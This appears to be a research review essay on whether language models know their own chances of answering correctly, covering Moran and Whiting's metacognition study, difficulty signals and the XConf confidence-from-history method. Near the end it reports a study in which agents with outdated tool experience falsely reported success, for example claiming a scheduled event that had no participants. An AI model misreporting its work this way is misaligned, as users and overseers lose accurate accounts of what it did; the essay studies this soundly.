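Probes need access to hidden states, which users of commercial models don't have. Most people who want to know how sure a model is ask it. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, M. Moran and Mark Whiting of Pareto AI asked 20 models, ranging from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, whether they could answer each question correctly. They then compared each model's replies with its actual results.

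They define individuated metacognition as a model's ability to judge whether it can answer a particular question. The judgement has to be specific to that model, go beyond any signal that models share, and be made without using the ability being judged. In the extended Rasch model, this means predicting δ without first solving the problem.

The six benchmarks had between 421 and 1,000 questions each. Moran and Whiting removed the Wikipedia passage that normally comes with each SQuAD question, so the models had to answer from memory. They also removed the answer options from MMLU-Pro. The other four benchmarks were LegalBench (here, questions about clauses in contracts), MATH, the olympiad problems of Omni-MATH, and SciCode, which tests scientific programming. Each model wrote a short explanation and then a yes or no, at temperature zero.

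### How many scales the answers need

Suppose model A says yes to 90% of the questions and model B says yes to 20%, all of them questions that A also says yes to. The two models could rank the questions by difficulty in the same order, with B using a stricter threshold for yes, but the ordinary correlation between their answers is only 0.17. Tetrachoric correlation avoids this problem. It assumes that each answer comes from a hidden continuous score, which each model cuts off at its own threshold, and it estimates the correlation between the hidden scores, which is 1 in this example.

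Moran and Whiting estimated this correlation for every pair of models, then used factor analysis to find how many independent scales are needed to reproduce the correlations. If one scale is enough, the models order the questions the same way and differ only in their thresholds. To see what chance alone would produce, the researchers shuffled each model's answers across the questions 100 times. This keeps each model's share of yes answers but removes any agreement with other models about particular questions.

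On SQuAD, the first factor accounted for 55% of the variance in the hidden scores, and on MMLU-Pro for 48%. Moran and Whiting describe confidence on factual and retrieval benchmarks as approximately one-dimensional. SQuAD's second factor, at 29%, seems too large for that, but they attribute it to models that say yes or no to almost everything, whose correlations are noisy. Pareto AI's *LLM Metacognition*, an account of an earlier stage with 19 models, reports that shuffled answers also produce a second factor of roughly 25%. (The caption of its chart mentions only about 2% for shuffled answers, which is hard to reconcile with this.)

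The description fits LegalBench less well. Its first two factors accounted for 36% and 31%, both above the level expected by chance. On MATH, no single scale stood out. The results for SciCode and Omni-MATH violated the method's assumptions, so Moran and Whiting treat the factor analysis of all three as exploratory.

Pareto AI also looked for the shared scale inside a model. The researchers took the average difference between Mistral 7B's hidden states for yes and for no, and added a multiple of it to the model's computation. Adjusting only this multiple was enough to make Mistral match any of the 19 models on roughly 80% of the questions. But a program that always says yes would also match a model on 80% of the questions if that model says yes 80% of the time. The best multiple closely followed each model's threshold (R² = 0.78), which is unsurprising because the threshold comes from the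 model's share of yeses, and the multiple changes how often Mistral says yes.

A single shared scale of confidence isn't necessarily a failing, because the models' results on SQuAD were also close to one-dimensional, with the first factor explaining 68% of the variance. A good estimate of how hard each question is for the models in general would therefore predict most of their results. Evidence that a model knows its own particular strengths and weaknesses would have to come from the remaining variation.

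### Whether the more confident model does better

Moran and Whiting measured pairwise calibration. For every question, they took the difference between two models' judgements and the difference between their results, each of which is 1, 0 or −1. They then measured how strongly these differences were correlated using Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1. For example, if Claude says yes and Gemini says no, Claude should be more likely than Gemini to answer correctly.

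This is close to a swap test on stated confidence. With c for a model's judgement and y for its result, the covariance of the differences is

cov(c_A − c_B, y_A − y_B) = [cov(c_A, y_A) + cov(c_B, y_B)] − [cov(c_A, y_B) + cov(c_B, y_A)].

The first bracket is self-prediction and the second is cross-prediction. Kendall's τ also responds to the balance between them, though it isn't a covariance. If confidence reflects only shared difficulty and the models are similar in accuracy and caution, the brackets cancel.

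The mean τ over all pairs was 0.037 on SQuAD and 0.025 on Omni-MATH. For comparison, Moran and Whiting paired each model's judgements and results with the other model's judgements and results on different questions, which removes cross-prediction but leaves self-prediction intact. On every benchmark except MATH, the actual τ was significantly lower than in this comparison, so one model's confidence must be quite informative about another model's results.

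Even the small positive values can arise without self-knowledge. If B gets every question wrong and always says no, the differences are just A's own judgements and results. τ then measures A's ordinary calibration, which could come entirely from shared difficulty. When Moran and Whiting compared only models of similar accuracy, τ vanished on every benchmark except MATH.

The comparison at similar accuracy is good evidence against a large self-advantage in stated confidence, but it could easily miss an AUROC advantage of 0.01. Suppose two equally accurate models say yes as often as they are right, and their results have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, as do their judgements. If each model's judgements predict its own results with an AUROC 0.01 higher than the other model's judgements do, the correlation between the differences is 0.04. The mean τ on SQuAD is therefore about what a self-advantage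 as small as the one in the swap tests of Xiao and colleagues would produce. For a single pair of models and 1,000 questions, τ has a standard error of roughly 0.03, and the comparison at similar accuracy used fewer pairs and only questions of middling difficulty.

### Confidence on contested questions

Moran and Whiting also compared the main confidence factor with the main performance factor. Each question has a position on both, and the correlation between the positions shows whether the questions that models expect to fail are the ones they do fail. They then repeated this for contested questions, where between 10% and 90% of the models said yes and between 10% and 90% were right:

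| Benchmark | Correlation, all questions | Correlation, contested questions |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 0.591 | 0.230 |
| Omni-MATH | 0.431 | 0.075 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.376 | 0.189 |
| SciCode | 0.277 | 0.149 |
| MATH | 0.209 | 0.000 |
| LegalBench | 0.038 | −0.028 |

So the link between confidence and performance does come largely from questions on which the models agree, though part of the drop is purely statistical, because cutting off the extremes of two variables usually lowers their correlation. (The appendix also counts 1,015 contested SQuAD questions, more than the 1,000 in the stated sample.)

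The one clear exception is MATH in a second version of the experiment, where the researchers took problems that a model had solved with the help of a partial solution and asked whether it could have solved them without that help. The correlation barely fell, from 0.360 to 0.344, so the abstract's claim that the relationship collapses across all benchmarks is too strong.

Models can also agree with one another without being accurate when they rate the difficulty of questions. Li, Chen and colleagues (*Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, 2025) had more than 20 models rate exam questions whose difficulty for students was known. The models' ratings agreed more with one another than with the student data, and each model's ratings predicted its own errors little better than chance. The models could see the correct answer while rating, which may have made it harder to judge whether they would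 have found it themselves.

### Asking all the models instead of one

If confidence is mostly a shared estimate of difficulty, averaging it over many models should give a better estimate. Moran and Whiting tested this on one model per benchmark, and two for SQuAD. They asked the target model about each question 20 times, with some randomness, and took its share of yeses as its own confidence. The alternative was the share of all the models that said yes when asked once. A third predictor was a simple classifier that used 40 features of the question and of the explanation the target wrote before its yes or no, such as length and the number of hedging words. These are the AUROCs:

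| Benchmark | Target model | Own confidence | Average of all models | Text classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | GPT-4o | 0.731 | 0.751 | 0.683 |
| SQuAD | Claude 3 Haiku | 0.622 | 0.750 | 0.657 |
| MMLU-Pro | GPT-4o | 0.632 | 0.630 | 0.706 |
| LegalBench | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.474 | 0.532 | 0.788 |
| MATH | GPT-4o | 0.630 | 0.742 | 0.703 |
| Omni-MATH | Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.664 | 0.728 | 0.619 |
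| SciCode | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.590 | 0.657 | 0.539 |

The average confidence of all models predicted the target's correctness better than the target's own confidence did in six of the seven cases, with a mean AUROC of 0.684 against 0.620. This is useful to anyone who can query 20 models. The target's own confidence could still contain private information, because averaging over many models also cancels out their individual errors, while asking one model repeatedly does not. A better test would add the target's own confidence to the average and check whether the prediction improves, but Moran and Whiting don't report one.

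They take the classifier's results as a sign that models write useful information in their explanations and then fail to use it when they answer yes or no. That is plausible, but the classifier also had the advantage of training on the target's graded answers, while the target had no record of its past results. On LegalBench, features of the question alone gave an AUROC of 0.662.

### Solving the problem first

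MATH was the exception in the pairwise test. Its mean τ was 0.072, and it stayed about the same when the two models were similar in accuracy. Moran and Whiting then separated reasoning models from the rest. The median τ was 0.129 for pairs with one model of each kind but was not significant for pairs of the same kind, so the MATH result no longer looked like individuated metacognition.

The explanations showed that this happened because reasoning models, when asked whether they could solve a problem, often tried to solve it first and based their reply on how the attempt went. To count such cases, the researchers used a program that looked for five signs of a solution, including phrases such as "which gives", numbered steps and a length of more than 120 words. They counted a response as a solution attempt if it had at least three. They had no labeled examples to test the program against and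 checked a sample by hand.

This does not count as self-knowledge under Moran and Whiting's definition, because the model is using the ability it is supposed to assess. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) also excludes it. That paper requires introspection to be more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less, and an outsider can give the model the problem and see what happens.

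*Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) uses a looser standard, under which a self-report counts as introspection if it accurately describes an internal state that helped cause the report. A model that tries a problem, gets stuck and says it can't solve it might meet this standard. Even self-simulation falls short of the stricter standard of Singh and colleagues, although they accept that it can give a model privileged access. Written-out solutions are an even weaker case, since anyone who reads them can judge how the attempt went.

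It seems right to exclude these trial solutions when looking for privileged access. They can still make confidence more useful, but each may take as much computation as an answer, which removes much of the reason for asking in advance.

It remains puzzling that the confidence of two reasoning models does not predict which of them does better. Each has made its own attempt at the problem, so their confidence should predict this if a trial solution reveals whether a model will succeed. Moran and Whiting think this result is what one would expect from computation without introspection. Two other explanations are that failed attempts often end in a confident wrong answer, and that reasoning models get so many of these problems right that few differences are left to predict.

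Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, studied the effect in a single model. They had Qwen2.5-7B write solutions to MATH problems, then showed it more and more of each solution and asked whether it could solve the problem correctly. Its judgements moved steadily towards a firm yes or a firm no. But the AUROC they report is for predicting the model's final yes or no, so the experiment shows that the model became more certain, not that its judgements became more accurate.

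In *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*, Cao, Qin and colleagues (2026) asked nine models for their confidence before solving and told them not to compute anything. On 100 problems involving text, code and images, this confidence had an AUROC of 0.818 for Gemini 3 Flash and 0.534 for Gemma 4. Some models can evidently give useful estimates without writing out a solution. The researchers didn't check whether Gemini's confidence would have predicted the other models' results just as well, which it might have on such a mixed set of problems.

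### Confidence as a measure of difficulty

If a model's confidence mostly reflects how hard a problem is for models in general, it should predict how often other models fail on the same problem. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (Bao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested this on two sets of 500 competition mathematics problems, HARP and E2H-AMC. Eight open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters attempted every problem. For each model, the paper defined a problem's difficulty as the share of the other seven models that got it wrong.

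One of their signals, perturbation inconsistency, measures whether a model changes its answer when the wording changes. The researchers rewrote each problem in seven ways, for instance as a dialogue or in Chinese, and calculated the share of the 21 pairs of answers that did not match. In one example, Qwen3-8B solved the original problem by choosing option E. On the rewritten versions it chose E twice and A three times, and twice gave no readable answer. Only four pairs match, so the inconsistency is 17/21, or 0.81. Six of the eight models had failed this problem. (Missing answers count as mismatches. Among the five readable answers alone, the inconsistency would be 0.60.)

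The table gives average rank correlations with difficulty. The last two columns cover only problems that the model itself solved, where the researchers report them:

| Signal | HARP | E2H-AMC | HARP, solved | E2H-AMC, solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation inconsistency | 0.532 | 0.557 | 0.423 | 0.550 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.509 | 0.508 | 0.398 | 0.476 |
| Length of the solution | 0.573 | 0.489 | 0.481 | 0.588 |
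| Model's rating of the difficulty | 0.466 | 0.390 | – | – |
| Stated chance of success | 0.386 | 0.293 | – | – |
| Confidence in words | 0.291 | 0.338 | – | – |
| Uncertainty about each token | 0.236 | 0.262 | 0.150 | 0.133 |

The inconsistency of a model's answers, their semantic entropy and the length of its solution tracked difficulty better than any stated signal, while its uncertainty about each token did worse. The best stated signal was a rating of how hard the problem would be for a strong AI model, which did better than the model's estimate of its own chances. Small differences between signals mean little, because some signals were available for all eight models and others for only four.

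On HARP, at least, these correlations are high relative to how well the models agree with each other about difficulty. When Bao and colleagues split the eight models into two groups of four in every possible way, the difficulty rankings from the two groups had a median correlation of 0.463. One model's inconsistency thus correlated slightly better with the results of the other seven than half the models typically did with the other half. On E2H-AMC, the median correlation between groups was 0.818, and no signal came close to it.

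The correlations for solved problems are the most relevant to individuated metacognition. A model's inconsistency predicted other models' failures even when its own answer was right, so inconsistency reflects difficulty that the models share as well as information about the model's own result. But one right answer doesn't mean that a model can solve a problem reliably, as Qwen's answers to the rewritten versions show. Some of the correlation may come from problems that the model solved by luck.

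In reading comprehension, logic and general knowledge, perturbation inconsistency also correlated with difficulty (0.24 to 0.48). This part of the study used only three models, so its measure of difficulty was coarse.

Bao and colleagues also used inconsistency to decide which questions a small model should pass to GPT-5.5. They passed only those with moderate inconsistency, because a small model can already answer the easiest questions and a strong model may also fail the hardest. This beat the best alternative in all four comparisons, but by less than one percentage point in three. In the fourth, with Phi-4, accuracy was 76.4%, compared with 72.1% for the best alternative.

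### What a yes or no leaves out

Moran and Whiting's main results use a single yes or no per question. A model that barely leans towards yes gives the same reply as one that is almost certain, so any private information in the degree of confidence is lost. The wording of the question may also matter. In *Beyond Confidence* (2026), models rated themselves on several dimensions, and the effort they expected a task to take was the best predictor of success more often than their confidence was.

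Another approach is to infer confidence from what models do. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* reports increasingly strong evidence that frontier models released since early 2024 can assess their own confidence and use it strategically. This is compatible with Moran and Whiting's findings, because a model could act sensibly on an estimate of how hard a question is for models in general.

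Models' hidden states may also contain information that their stated confidence doesn't reflect. Ashuach and colleagues used probes to find a small model-specific signal in hidden states on factual questions. Training can make far more of the available information usable. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) found that the stated confidence of ten small open models was almost unrelated to their accuracy, with a correlation of 0.04. After they fine-tuned each model together with a probe to predict the model's own accuracy, the correlation was 0.73 on topics left out of training. The two figures aren't entirely comparable, because the first is based on the models' stated confidence and the second on the probes' predictions.

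On topics unlike those in training, the trained confidence mostly followed how strongly the model favored one answer over the others, whether or not that answer was right. For Qwen3.5-9B on medical questions, it correlated 0.94 with the strength of this preference and 0.81 with accuracy. Yax and colleagues call this a first-person signal because it describes the model's own state. They didn't test whether the signal is specific to the model, and models may well be undecided on much the same questions.

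Fu and colleagues tested whether a model's judgement of what it can answer updates when its knowledge changes. They taught seven models new facts and, before and after, asked each model whether it could answer a given question. All seven answered more questions correctly afterwards, but in six of them the AUROC of the yes-or-no judgement fell. Qwen2.5-3B gained 12 percentage points in accuracy, while its AUROC dropped from 0.739 to 0.519, close to chance. A judgement that drew directly on the model's current knowledge should have updated with it, although fine-tuning on facts may also have disrupted how the model answers questions about what it can answer. When the researchers then trained the updated model on judgements of what it could answer, its AUROC rose to 0.790.

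## Estimating confidence from a model's own record or another model's

Developers usually train a correctness predictor on an answer history. A program can instead store the history and look up the relevant parts for each new question. XConf, a method from September 2026, does this to correct a model's confidence in its own answers. It keeps the history in a separate file, which makes it possible to swap in another model's history and measure how much worse the corrected confidence becomes.

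### Looking up similar attempts

XConf keeps a bank of a model's past attempts, called episodes. Each episode holds the task, the model's short critique of its own reasoning, its stated confidence, the grade, and a lesson the model wrote after learning the grade. For a new task, the model answers, writes a critique and states a confidence v. The first step, Recall, then finds the 50 most similar episodes. Similarity depends mainly on the task, the critique and the stated confidence, and ignores the answer. XConf fits a simple classifier to past grades and gives more weight to the features that help it.

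The first estimate is the model's success rate on those 50 episodes, weighted towards the ones with a similar stated confidence:

Recall = Σ π_j y_j / Σ π_j, with π_j = exp(−(v_j − v)² / (2 · 0.08²)).

Here y_j is 1 if the answer in episode j was right and 0 if it was wrong, and v_j is the confidence the model stated in that episode. An episode whose stated confidence is 5 points away from v gets a weight of 0.82, and one 15 points away gets 0.17.

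In the second step, Reflect, the model reads the eight most similar episodes with their grades and lessons. It must name a failure pattern that recurs in them and then state its confidence again. XConf outputs the average of the two estimates.

In one example, Gemini 2.5 Flash had to count the ways to place 2,500 chess kings on a 100 × 100 board so that no king can capture another and every row and column holds exactly 25. It answered 0 and stated 100% confidence, but the correct answer is 2. The 50 most similar episodes were olympiad combinatorics problems, and the model had solved 19 of them, or 38%. Weighting by confidence raised this to 44%. The model then read eight episodes, only one of which it had solved, wrote that it often makes wrong assumptions on problems with complex constraints, and lowered its confidence to 50%. The final estimate was 47%.

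### Results against ten samples

The researchers tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.5-397B on nine benchmarks, with reasoning modes turned off. Six of the benchmarks have a single answer to grade: MMLU-Pro, SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions), BBEH (a harder successor to BIG-Bench Hard), OlympiadBench, LiveCodeBench (programming) and MMMU-Pro (questions with images). The bank never contained the task XConf was judging.

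The main competitor was self-consistency, which has the model answer ten times and uses the agreement among the answers as its confidence. These are averages over the four models:

| Benchmark | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, ten samples | AUROC, XConf | ECE, ten samples | ECE, XConf |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.815 | 0.770 | 0.837 | 0.086 | 0.018 |
| SuperGPQA | 0.665 | 0.685 | 0.739 | 0.227 | 0.057 |
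| BBEH | 0.687 | 0.711 | 0.826 | 0.126 | 0.045 |
| OlympiadBench | 0.845 | 0.891 | 0.904 | 0.074 | 0.037 |
| LiveCodeBench | 0.702 | 0.768 | 0.865 | 0.339 | 0.040 |
| MMMU-Pro | 0.772 | 0.761 | 0.802 | 0.144 | 0.039 |

XConf had a higher AUROC than self-consistency with ten answers in 21 of the 24 combinations of model and benchmark, tied in two and had a lower AUROC in one (Qwen on OlympiadBench). It needs one full answer and a short second reply instead of ten answers, but it also needs graded episodes (almost 12,000 for MMLU-Pro), which self-consistency does not. On MMLU-Pro and BBEH, Recall overtook self-consistency with ten answers within the first hundred episodes for Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude, but took between 4,000 and 10,000 episodes for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

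On MMLU-Pro and MMMU-Pro, drawing ten samples did worse than asking the model for its confidence, so stated confidence is the stronger baseline. The lead over stated confidence is only 0.022 on MMLU-Pro and 0.030 on MMMU-Pro.

In the other three benchmarks, the model acts as an agent. It runs experiments in a text-based science world (ScienceWorld), operates everyday apps through code (AppWorld), or repairs real software (SWE-bench Verified). On these benchmarks, XConf was compared with the confidence the model stated after its attempt. XConf raised the average AUROC from 0.717 to 0.864 on AppWorld, where failed attempts often look clean, but only from 0.770 to 0.802 on SWE-bench. The main results exclude two further agent benchmarks because their transcripts revealed the outcome. In WebShop, for example, many transcripts contained the numerical reward.

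Asking the model a second time doesn't explain the improvement. When the researchers repeated the Reflect question without showing any episodes, the AUROC stayed about the same for Claude and fell for the other three models. Averaged over the six benchmarks with a single answer, Recall had an AUROC of 0.822 with stated confidence and 0.741 without it, while stated confidence alone had 0.748. So the record helps mostly by showing how often the model was right on similar tasks when it stated similar confidence.

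The Reflect step needs a capable model. In tests on four sizes of Qwen3.5, Recall worked almost as well at 4 billion parameters as at 397 billion, while Reflect got much worse between 27 billion and 9 billion. The model used for Reflect doesn't have to be the target model. Xiao and colleagues put five similar graded answers by Gemma 3 27B into a prompt and asked other models to judge a new answer. Qwen3-32B's AUROC rose from 0.725 to 0.796, while Qwen3-8B's fell slightly.

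### Borrowing another model's bank

To compare records, the researchers ran Recall for one model on a bank of another model's attempts at the same tasks and fitted the similarity weights to that bank. They kept the target model's own critique and stated confidence. The experiment varies the history, not the internals, so it can show whether a history contains information specific to one model, but it doesn't test for privileged access.

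On five of the six benchmarks, borrowing another model's bank lowered the AUROC by 0.03 to 0.06, whichever model supplied it. Borrowing failed systematically on the sixth, BBEH, where the four models' errors agree least.

Using another model's bank is worthwhile only if it loses less accuracy than the model's own bank adds over stated confidence. On LiveCodeBench, Recall averaged 0.862 with the models' own banks, compared with 0.702 for stated confidence, so it stays far ahead even after a loss of 0.043. On MMLU-Pro, the averages were 0.828 and 0.815, so a loss of even 0.03 would make Recall with another model's bank worse than stated confidence.

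The researchers conclude that models can share a record of which problems are hard, but not a record of their own failure patterns. Differences in how models express confidence could produce a similar loss. On BBEH, stated confidence had an ECE of 0.391 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.075 for Claude, so "90%" in one model's bank means something quite different in the other's. One result counts against this as the main cause. When Recall matched episodes only by critique and stated confidence, the cost of borrowing shrank on all six benchmarks, and on LiveCodeBench it fell from 0.043 to 0.012. If mismatched confidence were the main problem, relying on it more heavily should have made borrowing worse. The loss seems to come largely from matching by task, as one would expect if the models fail on different kinds of task. (Part of the reduction may be an artifact, because this version also did slightly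 worse on the models' own banks, by up to 0.012.)

A model's own bank is also less predictive when it comes from a different family of tasks, which lowered AUROC by a median of 0.08. The drop was largest for code because the other banks contain no programming. For Claude on BBEH, a bank made up of the other five benchmarks had an AUROC of 0.673, compared with 0.834 for the BBEH bank.

Merging all six banks gave an AUROC of 0.828. Merging neither helped nor hurt much in the five configurations the researchers tested, never changing the AUROC by more than 0.01. This is consistent with the lower AUROC from using only another model's bank, because a merged bank still contains the target's own episodes on the benchmark in question, and the lookup can skip the rest.

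Combining banks from two sources did help in one case where the sources were alike. A bank of Gemini 2.5 Flash's attempts at R2E-Gym, another set of software repair tasks, predicted its success on SWE-bench about as well as a SWE-bench bank did, with an AUROC of 0.720 to 0.734 against 0.726. Combining the two banks gave 0.748 to 0.779. For this model, using its own record on different but similar tasks lowered the AUROC little if at all, while using other models' records on identical tasks usually lowered it. But SWE-bench has only 500 tasks, so its bank was small and easy to match.

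A GCM's gain from pooling is compatible with all this, since a GCM takes the answer as input and learns from more histories, whereas a borrowed bank replaces one record with another of similar size. The closest counterpart to a GCM would be a bank that merges several models' attempts at the same tasks, but the researchers don't report one.

Drawing on other models' attempts can even be an advantage when the record is used to solve tasks. *MemCollab* (2026) compares different models' attempts at the same task and extracts general guidance into a shared memory. Agents did better with this memory than with one built only from their own attempts. Advice on how to solve a problem is mostly about the problem, so it transfers to other models more easily than a success rate does.

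### Holding difficulty constant

XConf might still do little more than recognize hard questions. To check, the researchers grouped questions by difficulty, measured as the share of the other three models that solved each one (0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1), and compared right and wrong attempts only within each group. Unlike the disagreement subset, these groups don't depend on the target model's own result, so they don't disadvantage predictors that use outside information.

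Over all nine benchmarks and four models, XConf's average AUROC fell from 0.844 to 0.788, and its lead over stated confidence from 0.079 to 0.052. The average hides large differences:

| Benchmark | XConf's lead over stated confidence, all questions | Lead within difficulty levels |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.022 | 0.016 |
| SuperGPQA | 0.074 | 0.015 |
| BBEH | 0.139 | 0.126 |
| OlympiadBench | 0.059 | 0.062 |
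| LiveCodeBench | 0.163 | 0.062 |
| MMMU-Pro | 0.033 | 0.010 |
| ScienceWorld | 0.040 | 0.024 |
| AppWorld | 0.148 | 0.135 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.037 | 0.023 |

The lead shrank by about four fifths on SuperGPQA, so most of the record's benefit there came from a better estimate of shared difficulty. It shrank by only a tenth on BBEH and AppWorld. Borrowing another model's record also failed on BBEH, which fits the idea that failures there are unusually specific to each model.

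The researchers conclude that XConf predicts more than difficulty and that the record shows how hard a question is for this particular model. However, three models with one result each can measure difficulty only roughly. Suppose models had no individual strengths, so that every model had the same chance of solving a given question, and that these chances were spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. Among the questions that exactly one of three models solved, the chances would still have a standard deviation of 0.20, compared with 0.29 overall. A predictor that knew only these chances would have an AUROC of 0.83 on all questions and 0.75 within the four levels. XConf's 0.84 and 0.79 are not much higher.

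The exact figures depend on how the chances are spread, but the control clearly leaves considerable shared difficulty in place. That difficulty could also explain part of the remaining 0.052 lead, since a large bank may estimate difficulty better than stated confidence does. With nineteen other models instead of three, the same imaginary predictor's AUROC within levels would fall to about 0.64, so a score of 0.79 would be much stronger evidence.

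The borrowing experiment doesn't have this weakness. If the record supplied only information about shared difficulty, another model's record should have worked about as well as the model's own. Together, the results make a reasonable case that a model's record holds some information about δ. They don't show whether the model has privileged access, because every version of the test used the target model's own stated confidence and critiques.

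### Who grades the record

The answers in a bank must be graded, but in practice there may be no answer key. The researchers therefore tried replacing the true grades with those of a language model that judged answers without seeing the key. Its grades matched the true ones 91% of the time. With the model-graded bank, XConf's AUROC was 0.871, level with ten-sample self-consistency, and it used a fifth of the compute.

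Recall did worse with a bank graded by the target model itself than with an ungraded bank, where it just averages the confidence the model stated on similar tasks. The self-grading counted an answer as right if it matched the one the model gave most often when asked repeatedly.

The difference lies in which grades are wrong. If a grader errs at random on 9% of episodes, a group of episodes with a true success rate s appears in the bank with a rate of

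0.91 · s + 0.09 · (1 − s) = 0.09 + 0.82 · s.

A true rate of 0.9 then appears as 0.83, and a true rate of 0.5 stays at 0.5. The estimates move towards 0.5, which makes calibration slightly worse but doesn't change their order.

A model's errors in grading itself are systematic. Suppose it was right on 25 of 50 similar tasks and confidently repeated the same wrong answer on 20 of the others. It would grade itself correct on 45 of the 50, the same as on a topic where it really is right 90% of the time. Tan and colleagues studied these self-consistent errors, which are the ones for which a model most needs a record. On questions where the model's most common answer was wrong, using the self-graded bank instead of a properly graded one raised the estimated confidence by 0.13 to 0.25. The AUROC fell by only 0.02 where the model's most common answer was right at least 86% of the time, but by 0.14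 to 0.24 where self-grading was poor.

An outside grader is only partly independent of the model it grades. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* warns that shared mistakes undermine the use of language models as judges. A judge that makes the same mistakes as the target model will record some of the target's confident errors as correct. Adding more judges has limited benefit, since Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges, which makes the ten worth about 3.5 independent ones. They suggest using a small set of trusted examples to find the mistakes that judges share. For a bank like XConf's, the most useful examples to check by hand would be answers that both the target model and the judge are sure about.

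### When the model or its tools change

A record describes the model that produced it. The researchers tested one kind of ageing by replaying LiveCodeBench in the order of its programming contests, so that the bank held only earlier problems. AUROC fell by 0.006 to 0.020. The models stayed the same throughout, so the test did not measure how well a record holds up when its model changes.

The problem is harder when the model is improving, because its older episodes gradually become those of a different model. The researchers suggest that a bank may have to discard old episodes as the model gets better, but they didn't test this. If the new version solves more problems of every kind, the old success rates will be too low, and a few hundred fresh grades should be enough to correct them. An update that changes which problems the model solves makes the old rates less reliable.

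An update can correct some of a model's answers and make others wrong. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) compared five pairs of successive open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The newer model was more accurate on average in every pair, by 4 to 20 percentage points, but it also got some questions wrong that its predecessor had answered correctly. When asked for the loudest animal on Earth, for example, Qwen2.5 chose the blue whale, the expected answer, and Qwen3 chose the howler monkey. A bank of Qwen2.5's answers would count this question as a success.

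On the multiple-choice questions of MMLU-Pro, the old model's low confidence predicted which of its correct answers would become wrong after an update, with an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.84. After an update, a bank could therefore give less weight to successes that the old model was unsure about. On the two programming benchmarks, the AUROC ranged from 0.44 to 0.70, which is too unreliable for that. Sheng and Lu studied which answers change, not confidence estimates based on old records, so how much a method like XConf would lose after an update is unknown. The loss from borrowing from a different model, 0.03 to 0.06 on most benchmarks, is a rough guide at best.

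An agent's record can become outdated even if its model doesn't change, because its tools may change. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) had six models complete a task with a tool such as a calendar, changed one detail of the tool without announcing it, and then gave the models a similar task. In one run, they renamed the calendar's field for participants from "attendees" to "guests". The agent received the new definition but still used the old name. It reported that it had scheduled the event, but the event had no participants.

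When the tool's documentation left out what a value meant, agents succeeded 63% of the time without earlier experience, 100% with valid experience and 23% with outdated experience. In 92% of the failed runs with outdated experience, the agent reported success.

These agents used their experience to decide what to do, and Xu and colleagues didn't ask them for confidence estimates. But the same change would make a bank of graded episodes misleading, because the bank would hold a run of confident successes with the old tool. XConf's prompt also tells the model to trust its track record over its gut feeling. The estimate would stay high until someone had graded enough new failures, and those failures would not show up in the agent's own reports.
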